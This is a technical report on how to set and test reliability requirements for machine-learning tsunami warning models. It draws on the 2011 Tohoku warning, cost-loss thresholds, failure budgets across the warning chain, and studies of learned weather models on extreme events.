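| IOC targets for tsunami centres | Advice; regional groups may adjust the values | Amplitude within a factor of 2, arrival within 5 per cent of travel time, set deadlines | Forecasts compared with gauges; time stamps; separate count of errors across the warning threshold |
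| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems; hazard warning is not listed in Annex III | Declared accuracy, resilience to faults and attacks | Written classification; accuracy statement; fault and security tests |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Binds federal agencies | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring and fail-safe for high-impact AI | Inventory entry; test report; signed assessment |
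| IEC 61508 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Failure target for the whole safety function | Failure budget from sensor to message, with outages included |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information only | None; offers classes of technology and levels of use | Reasoned choice of class and level |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Voluntary | Stated limits on output change over a stated range of inputs | Robustness tests or proofs for that range |
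| AMLAS | Voluntary method | Argument and evidence for each of six stages | Assurance case, with verification data the developers have not used |

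## Setting the reliability requirement

A requirement such as "the forecast shall be too low to trigger a needed evacuation in at most one in N dangerous events" needs a value for N. To choose it, a warning centre has to work out the consequences of each kind of failure and how often the whole warning chain can be allowed to fail. It can then give each part of the chain, including the model, a share of the permitted failures.

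The arithmetic here uses an invented coastal town as an example. Its authorities must warn people near the shore whenever a tsunami will reach a flow depth (the depth of water above the ground) of 1 metre in the town. A learned model receives data from twenty seabed pressure gauges, ten on each of two cables. One dangerous tsunami reaches the town every ten years on average, which is a high rate for a real coast. Each one is a demand, an occasion on which the warning system should act.

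### How a forecast can fail

| Failure | Example in the invented town | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | The water reaches 2 metres and no message goes out | Deaths and injuries that an evacuation would have prevented |
| Underestimate | The forecast is 0.6 metres and the water reaches 1.4 | The same, if the forecast falls below the warning threshold; otherwise, people who stop at a refuge that is too low |
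| Late warning | The forecast is right but arrives ten minutes before the wave | Deaths among people who need longer than that to reach safety |
| Wrong place | The warning goes to the next bay | A miss in one place and a false alarm in the other |
| False alarm | The town evacuates and the water stays in the harbour | Lost work, accidents on the roads, perhaps a weaker response next time |

Engineers often reduce these failures to a simpler scheme. *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards* (Sättele, Bründl and Straub, 2015) uses four outcomes: misses, false alarms, hits (an event with an alarm) and neutral outcomes (neither). These are easy to count, but they leave out the size, time and place of the wave. The centre therefore has to decide in advance which partial errors count as misses. In the invented town, an underestimate counts as a miss if the forecast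 is below 1 metre and the water reaches 1 metre or more. A forecast of 2 metres for a 4-metre wave would not count as a miss, although people who relied on it and sheltered on a first floor could die. A town with such shelters therefore needs a second limit at first-floor height.

A centre can also count fractions of a miss. In a Swiss debris-flow system that Sättele and colleagues studied, three alarm stations protect three places. If only two stations give the alarm, the event counts as 0.67 of a detection. A tsunami warning that reaches two thirds of the people at risk in time could count the same way.

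Errors in the arrival time can harm people even after a good tsunami warning. The Japan Meteorological Agency publishes the time when it expects the first wave to reach any part of a forecast region, but the wave may reach other parts an hour or more later. Someone who sees no wave at the published time and goes home may be caught when it arrives.

### The 2011 Tohoku warning

An earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011, and around 20,000 people died or went missing in the disaster. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first warning about three minutes after the earthquake, based on an estimated magnitude of 7.9. The actual magnitude was 9.0. Researchers had expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that region, so the estimate looked plausible and the agency accepted it.

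| Time | Main evidence | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:50 | Seismometers | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| 15:14 | Satellite-tracked buoy off Iwate | Over 10 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| 15:31 | Buoys and coastal gauges | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Over 10 m |
| Highest gauge reading | | At least 8.6 m | At least 8.5 m | At least 9.3 m |

The gauge readings are minimums because the tsunami damaged the instruments or cut off their data. Traces left by the water at Ofunato, in Iwate, showed heights of up to 16 metres.

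This warning would count as a success if scored only by hits and misses, since all three prefectures were in the highest warning category within minutes. The first estimate for Miyagi was also within a factor of two of the gauge reading, though the true height may have been greater. This is another reason to set a separate limit on underestimates.

Nobody knows how many deaths the low estimate caused. According to the agency, it may have led some people to think that the waves would not top the seawalls, possibly delaying evacuation. Makinoshima, Oishi and colleagues (2021) go further in *Early forecasting of tsunami inundation from tsunami and geodetic observation data*, writing that the underestimation increased the number of casualties, but they give no figure either. A harmful effect is plausible enough to plan for, but its size is too uncertain to use in a calculation.

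The agency could not calculate the moment magnitude in time because the shaking exceeded the range of most of the seismometers in Japan needed for the calculation. It did not upgrade its warning until 28 minutes after the earthquake, when the buoy had shown the sea rising quickly. By then, as Makinoshima and colleagues note, disrupted communications kept the updates from some residents. A model that corrects a bad forecast after half an hour is therefore less useful than its final accuracy suggests.

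Accurate messages can also mislead. Early bulletins reported measured waves of 0.2 metres, which the agency thinks may have led people to believe the tsunami was small. It now withholds measured coastal heights of 1 metre or less while its highest warning is in force, and says only that it is observing the tsunami.

The agency accepts more overestimates to avoid underestimates, because a second warning may never arrive if the power fails. Under its new rules, for example, it assumes the largest expected earthquake when in doubt. It also cut the number of height classes from eight to five and announces the upper limit of each, so it reports a forecast of 3.2 metres as 5 metres. Scientific American's *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates* describes this as giving up precision to avoid misunderstanding. Besides these cautious rules, the agency added new checks. When applied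 to the 2011 recordings, one of them gives a magnitude of 8.8 within 140 seconds, early enough for the first warning.

### Do false alarms weaken the response?

If false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, a cautious policy will lead to deaths later. Most of the evidence comes from tornadoes in the United States, where there are enough warnings to study. Researchers there use the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. The National Weather Service tracks its own performance with this ratio, along with lead time, missed events and the share of events detected (Trainor et al., 2015).

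Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found a strong "cry wolf" effect. They compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, holding other factors constant. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher when the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas). The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods. The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also reports that people act on warnings less over time when the hazard has a high false alarm ratio.

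Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. About 75 per cent of American tornado warnings are false alarms, yet the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action. They concluded that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown".

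Data on deaths are stronger evidence than survey answers, because people may not do what they report. But areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways a statistical model does not capture, such as housing quality. Local accounts are weaker evidence than either deaths or surveys. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes a forecaster who has no doubt that false alarms killed people in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2011, when almost 80 per cent of warnings there were false. He may be right, but nobody can tell from one city what would have happened with fewer false alarms.

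It is also unclear how well any of this applies to tsunamis. A county in the American South may receive several tornado warnings a year, while the invented town might receive a few tsunami warnings in a decade. People there might forget a false one, or it might be the only warning they have ever had. The requirement should therefore still work if the cry wolf effect turns out to be real. Being open about why a warning was wrong is an easy precaution, and the UCL Warning Research Centre lists it as a way to maintain trust.

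Assessors should check which measure of false alarms a developer reports, because two accurate figures for the same system can differ widely. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false, while Sättele and colleagues use the probability of a false alarm when there is no event. Suppose that in ten years the invented town has one dangerous tsunami and fifty harmless offshore earthquakes, and the centre warns for the tsunami and for three of the earthquakes. The false alarm ratio is then 75 per cent (three of four warnings), while the probability of a false alarm is 6 per cent (three of fifty harmless earthquakes).

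### The cost-loss rule

A centre that warns after more earthquakes will have fewer misses but more false alarms. To find the best balance, someone has to assign costs to the possible outcomes, as Sättele and colleagues write. The simplest version uses two amounts: C, the cost of acting (here, evacuating), and L, the loss that acting prevents if the dangerous event happens. L excludes damage that the wave would do anyway, such as flooded buildings.

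| | Dangerous tsunami | No dangerous tsunami |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | C | C |
| Do not warn | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability of a dangerous tsunami, given everything the centre knows at that moment. If it warns, the cost is C either way. If it does not warn, the expected cost is p × L. Warning is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, which gives the rule:

**Warn when p > C/L.**

In the invented town, an evacuation costs 2 million dollars and avoids a loss of 100 million when a dangerous tsunami arrives. The town should therefore evacuate when the probability of a dangerous tsunami is above a threshold of 2/100, or 2 per cent. A forecast of 3 per cent is enough, even though it means a 97 per cent chance that nothing dangerous will happen.

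At this threshold, the town breaks even. If it evacuates fifty times on forecasts of exactly 2 per cent, it spends 100 million and, on average, avoids one loss of 100 million, with 49 false alarms for one correct warning. Many real warnings would go out at higher probabilities, so the actual share of false alarms would be smaller. It could still be large enough for the cry wolf effect to matter, which the simple rule doesn't take into account.

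To include this effect, let D be the future harm from one false alarm. If one false alarm reduces the town's response to the next tsunami by one percentage point, D is 1 per cent of L, or 1 million. The expected cost of warning now is then C + (1 − p) × D, and the threshold becomes (C + D)/(L + D). For the invented town this is 3/101, or about 3 per cent. An effect five times as strong would raise the threshold only to 7/105, or just under 7 per cent. The disputed size of the effect therefore matters for the threshold, but in this example no plausible value would justify waiting until a tsunami is more likely than not.

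The rule also depends on p being right. If dangerous tsunamis follow 10 per cent of the forecasts that a model labels "1 per cent", the town will fail to evacuate when it should. The amounts also change with circumstances. L is larger on a summer afternoon with a crowded beach than on a winter night, so the threshold should be lower on that afternoon.

### When the loss is human life

A tsunami warning mainly protects lives, so L can't be calculated until someone assigns a monetary value to a life. If the invented town's loss of 100 million consisted only of 50 deaths, each life would be valued at 2 million. At 20 million each, L would be 1,000 million and the threshold would fall from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. No measurement can settle which value is right. A threshold of 0.2 per cent is also hard to use, because the model would have to distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1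 in 200, and no coast has had enough tsunamis to check whether the model can do so.

People may reasonably object to the rule because it compares averages. It treats a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths the same as ten certain deaths, although 1,000 deaths at once can destroy a community. It also adds together losses that fall on different people. A hotel owner loses money from a false alarm, while a family living by the harbour bears the risk of a missed warning.

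Evacuations can kill people, for instance through road accidents or by moving patients out of a hospital, and C should include these deaths. If the hazard is unlikely enough, evacuating would kill more people than it saved, so even a very high value on life does not justify warning every time.

A more defensible approach is to set a limit on misses first, as a safety decision, and then choose the threshold that produces the fewest false alarms within that limit. The cost-loss calculation can then be used to check what the limit implies. A model that misses 1 per cent of dangerous tsunamis costs the invented town about 100,000 a year on average (one tenth of a tsunami a year × 0.01 × 100 million). If the town could halve these misses by accepting one extra false alarm every ten years, it would save 50,000 a year but spend 200,000 a year on the extra false alarms. If L, the loss from a missed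 tsunami, were 1,000 million instead, it would save 500,000 a year for the same 200,000. Choosing the stricter limit therefore means, in effect, choosing the higher value of life, and the authorities, rather than the model's developer, should make that choice openly.

### Dividing the requirement among the parts

A limit for the whole chain does not specify how good the model must be. Sättele and colleagues offer a method for connecting the two. They sketch the warning system, from sensors to sirens, and turn the sketch into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a part or step and each arrow shows that one depends on another. Every node has a table with the probability that it works, given the state of the nodes before it.

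Most of these tables follow one of two patterns. In an AND connection, every part has to work, as when a siren needs both its own electronics and mains power. In an OR connection, one of several parts is enough, as when either of two groups of sensors can trigger the alarm. The analyst then sets the first node to "event" and reads off the probability of an alarm, which is the probability of detection. Setting that node to "no event" gives the probability of a false alarm.

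The method covers both technical reliability, which is whether components keep working, and inherent reliability, which is whether the system interprets good data correctly. A learned model falls under inherent reliability. For the debris-flow system at the Illgraben in Switzerland, the analysts used sensor data from 44 past events. Sensor placement and alarm thresholds strongly influenced the results, while broken components had little effect because the system had enough spares.

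Reliability also depends on the people who decide whether to evacuate. Above Preonzo, also in Switzerland, 300,000 cubic metres of rock fell on 15 May 2012. Sättele and colleagues simulated two kinds of expert team watching the slope. The cautious team evacuated if fewer than six sensors still worked or if 20 per cent of them predicted a collapse the next day. The bolder team evacuated only if fewer than three still worked or if 50 per cent predicted a collapse. The team's risk tolerance significantly affected how reliably the evacuation came in time. The success rate of the decision step therefore depends on written rules that a centre can change.

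For the invented town, the requirement looks like this:

| Part of the chain | Success means | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The gauges deliver usable data | 0.99 |
| Model | The forecast is at least 1 metre when the water will reach 1 metre | 0.99 |
| Decision | The centre issues the warning without harmful delay | 0.98 |
| Delivery | The warning reaches the people at risk in time | 0.95 |
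| Whole chain | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 | 0.91 |

All four parts have to work (an AND connection), so their success rates multiply. The invented town's model is allowed to miss 1 per cent of demands, and the whole chain fails in about 9 per cent, which is within the range for the lowest integrity level in IEC 61508. With one dangerous tsunami every ten years, the chain would fail about once in 115 years and the model about once in 1,000 years. These intervals are too long to check the 1 per cent in operation, so the evidence for it has to come from tests.

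By the table's figures, a perfect model would raise the chain's success rate only from 0.91 to 0.92, while raising delivery from 0.95 to 0.99 would bring it to 0.95. A town in this position should therefore spend its next budget on sirens and phone alerts before it pays for a better network. A centre could instead allow each of the four parts the same failure rate, about 2.3 per cent, and still reach 0.91. But it makes more sense to set strict limits where they are cheap to meet, as long as records, outage logs and drills support every figure.

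The model's 1 per cent is a proportion of dangerous tsunamis, not of all forecasts, and developers rarely report their results in this form. Makinoshima and colleagues trained a neural network on 10,000 simulated tsunamis and tested it on 1,000 others. With five minutes of data, its average error in the maximum height at one point on land was about 0.4 metres. This is a good result for the large tsunamis in the test, all from earthquakes of magnitude 9.0 to 9.2. But the average error does not show what proportion of tsunamis above 1 metre the network would forecast below 1 metre. To support the invented town's 1 per cent, a developer has to count those cases, using a test set with many tsunamis only slightly above the threshold.

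None of these rates includes the public's response. Sättele and colleagues multiply the probability of detection by the probability that people comply, and for the Illgraben the product is the share of the risk that the system removes. They start from a compliance rate of 0.95, taken from studies of behaviour at red lights, and reduce it for false alarms and short lead times. If 95 per cent of people in the invented town complied, the chain would remove about 87 per cent of the avoidable loss. The red-light figure may be far too high for an evacuation in the middle of the night. The reduction for false alarms comes from an experiment in which students responded to alarms of varying reliability, so the evidence for it is no stronger than the tornado studies.

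### When one earthquake damages several parts

Multiplying the four rates gives the right answer only if each rate holds during a dangerous tsunami, given that the earlier parts have worked. Centres usually measure the rates on ordinary days, but the earthquake that causes a tsunami can damage the warning system.

At Preonzo, the automatic part of the warning system had a 0.988 probability of getting its warning to the experts in normal operation. But the slope destroyed sensors as it began to give way, and one day before the collapse, the estimated probability that a given sensor had failed was 0.4. The designers had planned for this, since the system alerted the experts to technical failures as well as to movement.

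In 2011, damage affected every stage of Japan's warning chain. Most of the offshore sensors failed before the tsunami reached the mainland, according to work that Sättele and colleagues cite. The Japan Meteorological Agency lost data because of damaged stations, broken land lines and long power cuts. The same power cuts disabled some public warning channels, and in the city of Iwaki, where about 460 people died, many residents told officials they had not heard any broadcasts, according to the South China Morning Post's *Lessons from Japan's 2011 tsunami help save lives in latest earthquake*. The quick magnitude estimate also failed.

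Suppose that one in five of the invented town's dangerous tsunamis follows an earthquake violent enough to do this kind of damage, and that in those cases the sensors succeed with a probability of 0.8 and delivery with a probability of 0.6. The chain works in only 47 per cent of the violent cases (0.8 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.6), and the success rate over all dangerous tsunamis falls from 91 to 82 per cent. The loss of life would probably rise disproportionately, because the most violent earthquakes tend to raise the largest waves.

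Multiplying probabilities is most misleading when a system has backups. The invented town could have got its 0.99 for the sensors by assuming that each cable has a 10 per cent chance of being out and that the model can work with either one. If the cables fail independently, the chance that both are out is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. But if half of each cable's failures come from earthquakes that cut both, the chance is about 5 per cent, five times the permitted amount. The second cable still helps, but much less than it would if the failures were independent. Similarly, a gauge failure can disable both the model and a fallback method that uses the same gauges.

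When parts work in series, so that a warning needs all of them, shared damage has the opposite effect. The town loses one warning if a cable breaks and a siren fails in the same event, but two if they fail in separate events. In the example with violent earthquakes, the average success rates are 0.95 for the sensors and 0.88 for delivery. Multiplying them gives 81 per cent, slightly below the correct 82. An assessor should therefore worry less about multiplying the rates than about rates measured on quiet days and backups that are not really separate.

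A centre can deal with both problems by writing two sets of success rates, one for distant earthquakes that leave the town intact and one for local earthquakes that damage it. For the second set, it should list everything that any two parts of the chain share, such as a power line, a cable landing point, a building or a mobile network. The Technical University of Munich's *Quantifying the reliability and effectiveness of warning systems for natural hazards*, which summarises the guidance from Sättele's project, recommends spare components, a control system and protection against outside causes of failure. In addition to its older methods, Iwaki now sends warnings to every mobile phone in the area, by email and over local radio. The value of these extra channels in the next great earthquake depends on how many still work when the power goes out.

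## Testing on events that rarely happen

The invented town's developer has to show by testing that the model misses at most 1 per cent of dangerous tsunamis. If the model misses none in the tests, that result puts an upper limit on its miss rate, and the limit falls as the number of tests grows. The result does not prove that the miss rate is zero, because a model that misses one tsunami in 200 will usually get through 50 tests without a miss.

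### The limit set by a clean test

Let p be the probability that the model misses a dangerous tsunami. It gets one tsunami right with probability 1 − p and, if the tests are independent, all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. An assessor can therefore rule out every value of p that would give a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. This is what "95 per cent confidence" means here. The highest value that remains is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05, which gives:

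**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Dangerous tsunamis tested, none missed | The miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 480 | 0.6% |

Suppose the invented town has recordings of three historical tsunamis. A model that forecasts all three correctly could still miss more than half of all dangerous tsunamis. To support the 1 per cent requirement with real events alone, the model would have to forecast 299 of them without a miss, which would take about 3,000 years at one every ten years. The developer also has 480 simulated dangerous tsunamis. If the model missed none of those, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.6 per cent, which is within the requirement.

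Only dangerous events count towards n. If a developer reports a test on 10,000 scenarios and the water reaches 1 metre in 200 of them, n is 200. The harmless scenarios are still useful for measuring how often the model raises a false alarm.

A single miss raises the number of tests needed to support the 1 per cent limit from 299 to 473, and a second miss raises it to 628. If developers retrain the model to get the missed event right, they need new scenarios for the next test, because a clean result on a test set they have used to improve the model no longer supports the limit. They also have to fix the size of the test in advance, because otherwise they could stop while the record is clean.

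Good models can also fail this test. A model that misses 0.5 per cent of dangerous tsunamis, half the rate the town allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 tests without a miss. For a model that misses 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. A sensible developer therefore plans a larger test that permits a few misses.

### When the simulated figure holds

The 0.6 per cent limit applies to tsunamis produced in the same way as the 480 in the test. It applies to real tsunamis only if the simulator is accurate and the scenarios resemble the events that will strike the town.

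Suppose the simulator makes every wave 20 per cent too low. A real tsunami that reaches 1.2 metres in the town then appears in the scenario set as 0.96 metres, and a model that copies the simulator perfectly will forecast 0.96 metres. This would be scored as a correct forecast of a harmless wave, although the model would miss the real, dangerous one. If one in ten of the town's dangerous tsunamis reaches between 1 and 1.25 metres, the model will miss all of those, and its real miss rate will be at least 10 per cent even with no misses in the test.

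The choice of scenarios can cause a similar error. Suppose that the 480 scenarios include only earthquakes on the main plate boundary, but 5 per cent of the town's dangerous tsunamis have other causes. The test contains no evidence about these, and the model might miss every one. The limit for all dangerous tsunamis then rises from 0.6 per cent to about 5.6 per cent. The test can also make the model look better than it is if half of the test tsunamis are 5 metres high but such waves are rare, because the model is unlikely to forecast a 5-metre wave as below 1 metre. The developer should either match the mix of scenarios to the expected frequencies or weight the results accordingly.

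The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 480 scenarios come from 60 fault locations, each with eight variations in the size and pattern of the movement. If the model gets all eight right or all eight wrong at each location, the test provides only as much evidence as 60 independent events, and the limit rises to about 5 per cent. The effective number of independent events will usually be between 60 and 480, and the developer should report both numbers.

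### Building the scenario set

The developer should start by listing every source that could send a dangerous tsunami to the town, including distant ones. For each source, the scenarios should include earthquakes up to the largest that geologists consider possible there, even if the largest on record is much smaller. Scenarios based on what researchers expected off north-eastern Japan before 2011 would have included only earthquakes much smaller than the one that occurred that year. The developer should also vary the depth of the fault and the pattern of slip (how far the rock moves at each point), because earthquakes of the same magnitude can produce very different waves.

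Unusual tsunami mechanisms need their own scenarios. Outer-rise faults, for example, lie on the ocean side of a deep-sea trench, where the plate bends before it sinks and the crust tends to pull apart instead of being squeezed. Submarine landslides are harder to simulate because a simulator designed for earthquakes cannot represent moving sediment without a separate model. They can also raise a large wave with little shaking, so seismometers may give no useful estimate of its size. A developer who cannot simulate landslides credibly should leave them out of the declared input range. If one happens, though, the seabed gauges will still record the wave and the forecasting model will still produce a forecast. Even rough landslide scenarios can show whether that forecast would be dangerously low.

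Another way to extend a scenario set is to construct extreme events that nobody has observed, as forecasters have begun to do with storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from a real hurricane and use a computer to search for small changes to the initial weather that would lead to a much worse outcome. From Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, they obtained a storm that turned west towards the United States, as Sandy did in 2012. Its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, which means a stronger storm. The developer of a tsunami model could search in the same way for earthquakes that the model underestimates. Such events are only as believable as the model that produced them, so a geologist should review them before anyone uses them as tests.

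When the set is complete, the developer divides it into training and test scenarios. All variations of one earthquake should go in the same group, because a model can do well on a test event if it was trained on a near-copy. The necessary distance between training and test events depends on the model. Coffing, Tipton and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced Order Modeling for Tsunami Forecasting with Bayesian Hierarchical Pooling*, build a simplified physical model from a single simulated tsunami. They assume that its wave patterns can also describe other tsunamis that start nearby or come from earthquakes of similar size, and caution that standard models of this type may lose reliability when the wave behaves in unfamiliar ways. A developer can check such an assumption by testing at increasing distances from the training events and noting where the errors start to grow. The developer should then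 include that distance in the declared input range.

A second simulator helps to reveal errors in the first. Another team should run part of the test set with a different program and, if possible, different maps of the seabed. If the model does much worse on these tsunamis, it has probably learned peculiarities of the first simulator. If the two simulators disagree by 20 per cent on the height of a wave, a test against either one cannot show that the model is accurate to better than 20 per cent. Agreement between the simulators is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because many tsunami programs solve the same simplified equations.

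The last part of the test uses historical tsunamis. The developer should feed the model the original sensor recordings and compare its forecasts with the measured heights. The developer must not have used these events to train the model, choose its design or adjust the simulator. Three events provide very little evidence about the miss rate, but they are the only direct check on whether the simulated sea resembles the real one.

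### A tsunami model tested on published earthquakes

Ragu Ramalingam, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing nearshore and onshore tsunami hazard approximation with machine learning surrogates*, tested their model using both a random split of simulated events and a set of reconstructed historical earthquakes. They built the model to speed up long-term hazard studies, not to issue warnings. Its input is four hours of wave heights from points where the sea is 100 metres deep, and by then a nearby tsunami would already have flooded the coast. The results therefore do not show how well a model could forecast in the first minutes, but the test design is useful for any tsunami model.

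The team simulated 559 earthquakes on the plate boundary off north-eastern Japan with a program called GeoClaw. In 383 of them, a single flat fault slipped evenly, and in the other 176, six to twelve smaller faults moved together. One neural network learned to forecast the wave close to the shore, and another learned to forecast the greatest flood depth on land, for three places on the coast: Rikuzentakata, Ishinomaki and Sendai.

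The team first tested the network with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the events at random into five equal groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group once. This makes good use of a small set of scenarios, because every event is used to test a network that was not trained on it. Near the shore, the average squared error ranged from 0.042 to 0.197. On land it ranged from 0.169 to 1.129 across the groups and places, so the accuracy of the flood maps depended heavily on which events were in the training set.

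A random split also puts related events in both the training and test sets. Ragu Ramalingam and colleagues link one excellent forecast to training events at the same fault location with a different slip pattern. Their cross-validation is therefore a better test of how well the networks interpolate between known earthquakes than of how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

The second test addressed that question more directly. The team used five published source models (reconstructions of how the fault moved), one each for the tsunamis of 1896, 1933 and 1968 and two for the 2011 tsunami. The 1933 earthquake was of the outer-rise type, which the training set did not include, and the 1968 earthquake lay outside the region covered in training.

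| Tsunami | Points in Rikuzentakata correctly forecast as flooded or dry | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, two source models | 90% and 93% | Flood depth too low, with errors of up to 5 metres |
| 1896 and 1933 | 65% and 83%, in one order or the other | Too many points flooded |
| 1968 | 96% | Flood depth too low |

The 2011 result shows why an assessor should not accept a single accuracy figure. A map can be correct at 90 per cent of its points and still show a second floor as safe when the water will cover it. The networks forecast the waves near the shore better than the flood on land, but their timing of the highest wave was wrong by up to 107 minutes at Rikuzentakata and 193 minutes at Sendai. These timing errors occurred when a network underestimated the true highest wave, so that a different wave became the highest in its forecast.

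The forecasts also fitted small tsunamis less well than large ones. Ragu Ramalingam and colleagues attribute this to training on squared errors, which gives most weight to the largest waves. This may be acceptable for long-term hazard studies, but it is a serious weakness for a warning centre, because the decision to evacuate depends on waves of about 1 metre.

In both tests, the "true" heights and depths came from GeoClaw, so the historical test compares the networks with a simulation of each tsunami, not with the marks the water left on buildings. The team had adjusted GeoClaw to fit measurements from the 2011 tsunami, so that event cannot serve as an independent check on the simulator. Even if the networks had made no dangerous errors, the upper limit on the miss rate would still be 53 per cent, because the test included only four separate tsunamis.

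### Storms that the model has never seen

Weather forecasters have many more extreme events to test on than tsunami centres do, so they can study more directly whether a learned model can forecast an event stronger than any in its training data. An event that is physically possible but has never been recorded is often called a "gray swan".

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained FourCastNet, a learned weather model, without strong storms to test whether it could still forecast them. They removed every sample in which the air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This took out a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained another version after deleting a quarter of the data at random while keeping the strong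 storms. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023, starting each forecast from 51 slightly different initial states.

The version trained on all the data and the one with random deletions both did fairly well at forecasting how these storms would strengthen, though they somewhat underestimated it. The version trained without strong storms failed, forecasting pressures that barely went below 980 hectopascals, while Category 5 cyclones in this dataset fall below 970. When the team started it from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted a moderate Category 3 storm. Yet it did as well as the other versions on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and storm paths, so nobody could have found the problem from its average scores.

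The reduced training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but these did not help because they form and grow differently. A scenario set for a tsunami model therefore needs to cover different causes of waves as well as the right range of wave heights. A model trained on 3-metre waves from plate-boundary earthquakes may still perform poorly on a 3-metre wave from a landslide.

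The model could learn from similar storms elsewhere. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific, forecasts for that ocean were much better than those of a model trained without any strong cyclones. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, they were about as good as with the full data. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that two machine-learning models forecast the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the highest value for that region in the training data. The reported explanation is that comparable rain had fallen in other parts of the world. A tsunami model for a single town can probably learn less from events elsewhere, since flooding there depends on the shape of the town's own bay.

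Learned models in operational use have strong cyclones in their training data, and they do better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three recent learned ensemble models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two that run operationally outperformed the European physical ensemble, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. This is consistent with the FourCastNet experiment, which tested the model on storms of a strength absent from its training data.

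The developer of a tsunami model can repeat the experiment with little effort. For the invented town, the developer would delete every scenario in which the water rises above 3 metres, retrain the model and test it on the deleted scenarios. Testing a second version, retrained with the same number of scenarios deleted at random, would show how much of any loss of accuracy comes from having less data. If the first version forecasts 2.5 metres for a 6-metre wave, the town would still evacuate, but people would shelter too low. The model trained on every scenario might then make the same mistake with a tsunami larger than any of them.

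Some learned models may pass such a test. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, which generates artificial rainstorms. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, and StormGen still produced storms in the withheld range. However, they had set it to generate extreme storms, whereas a warning model has to identify extreme events from sensor data alone.

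### The dispute over record-breaking weather

The largest comparison on real events is by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They divided the world's land into a grid and looked for values in 2020 that broke the 1979 to 2017 record for the same cell and month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These counts overstate the independent evidence, as the team acknowledges, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

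Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all weather conditions, the learned models mostly had smaller errors. For record-breaking events, HRES was better at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if that record loosely limited their forecasts. The pattern was the same in 2018. Zhang and colleagues conclude that weather services should keep running both kinds of model in parallel.

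There is a statistical objection to this result. If testers look only at the occasions when a record fell, a model that forecasts records all the time will score well, because its false alarms never enter the calculation. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The team knew of the problem and added tests that count false alarms, in which HRES again came out ahead. But when Zhang and other statisticians returned to the question with data from 2022 and a different set of learned models, the picture became less clear. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted both kinds of error for all four models:

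| Model | Heat: records missed / false alarm ratio | Cold: records missed / false alarm ratio | Wind: records missed / false alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 47% / 65% | 49% / 46% | 62% / 62% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% / 50% | 94% / 43% | 96% / 76% |
| GraphCast | 70% / 50% | 70% / 37% | 91% / 68% |
| Aurora | 73% / 29% | 65% / 22% | 90% / 36% |

HRES missed the fewest records of every type, but it forecast about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred. The learned models forecast far too few records. Which model ranks best therefore depends on how the score weighs misses against false alarms. HRES ranks best if testers consider only the records that occurred. At longer lead times, it does worse than the learned models under a common score that penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

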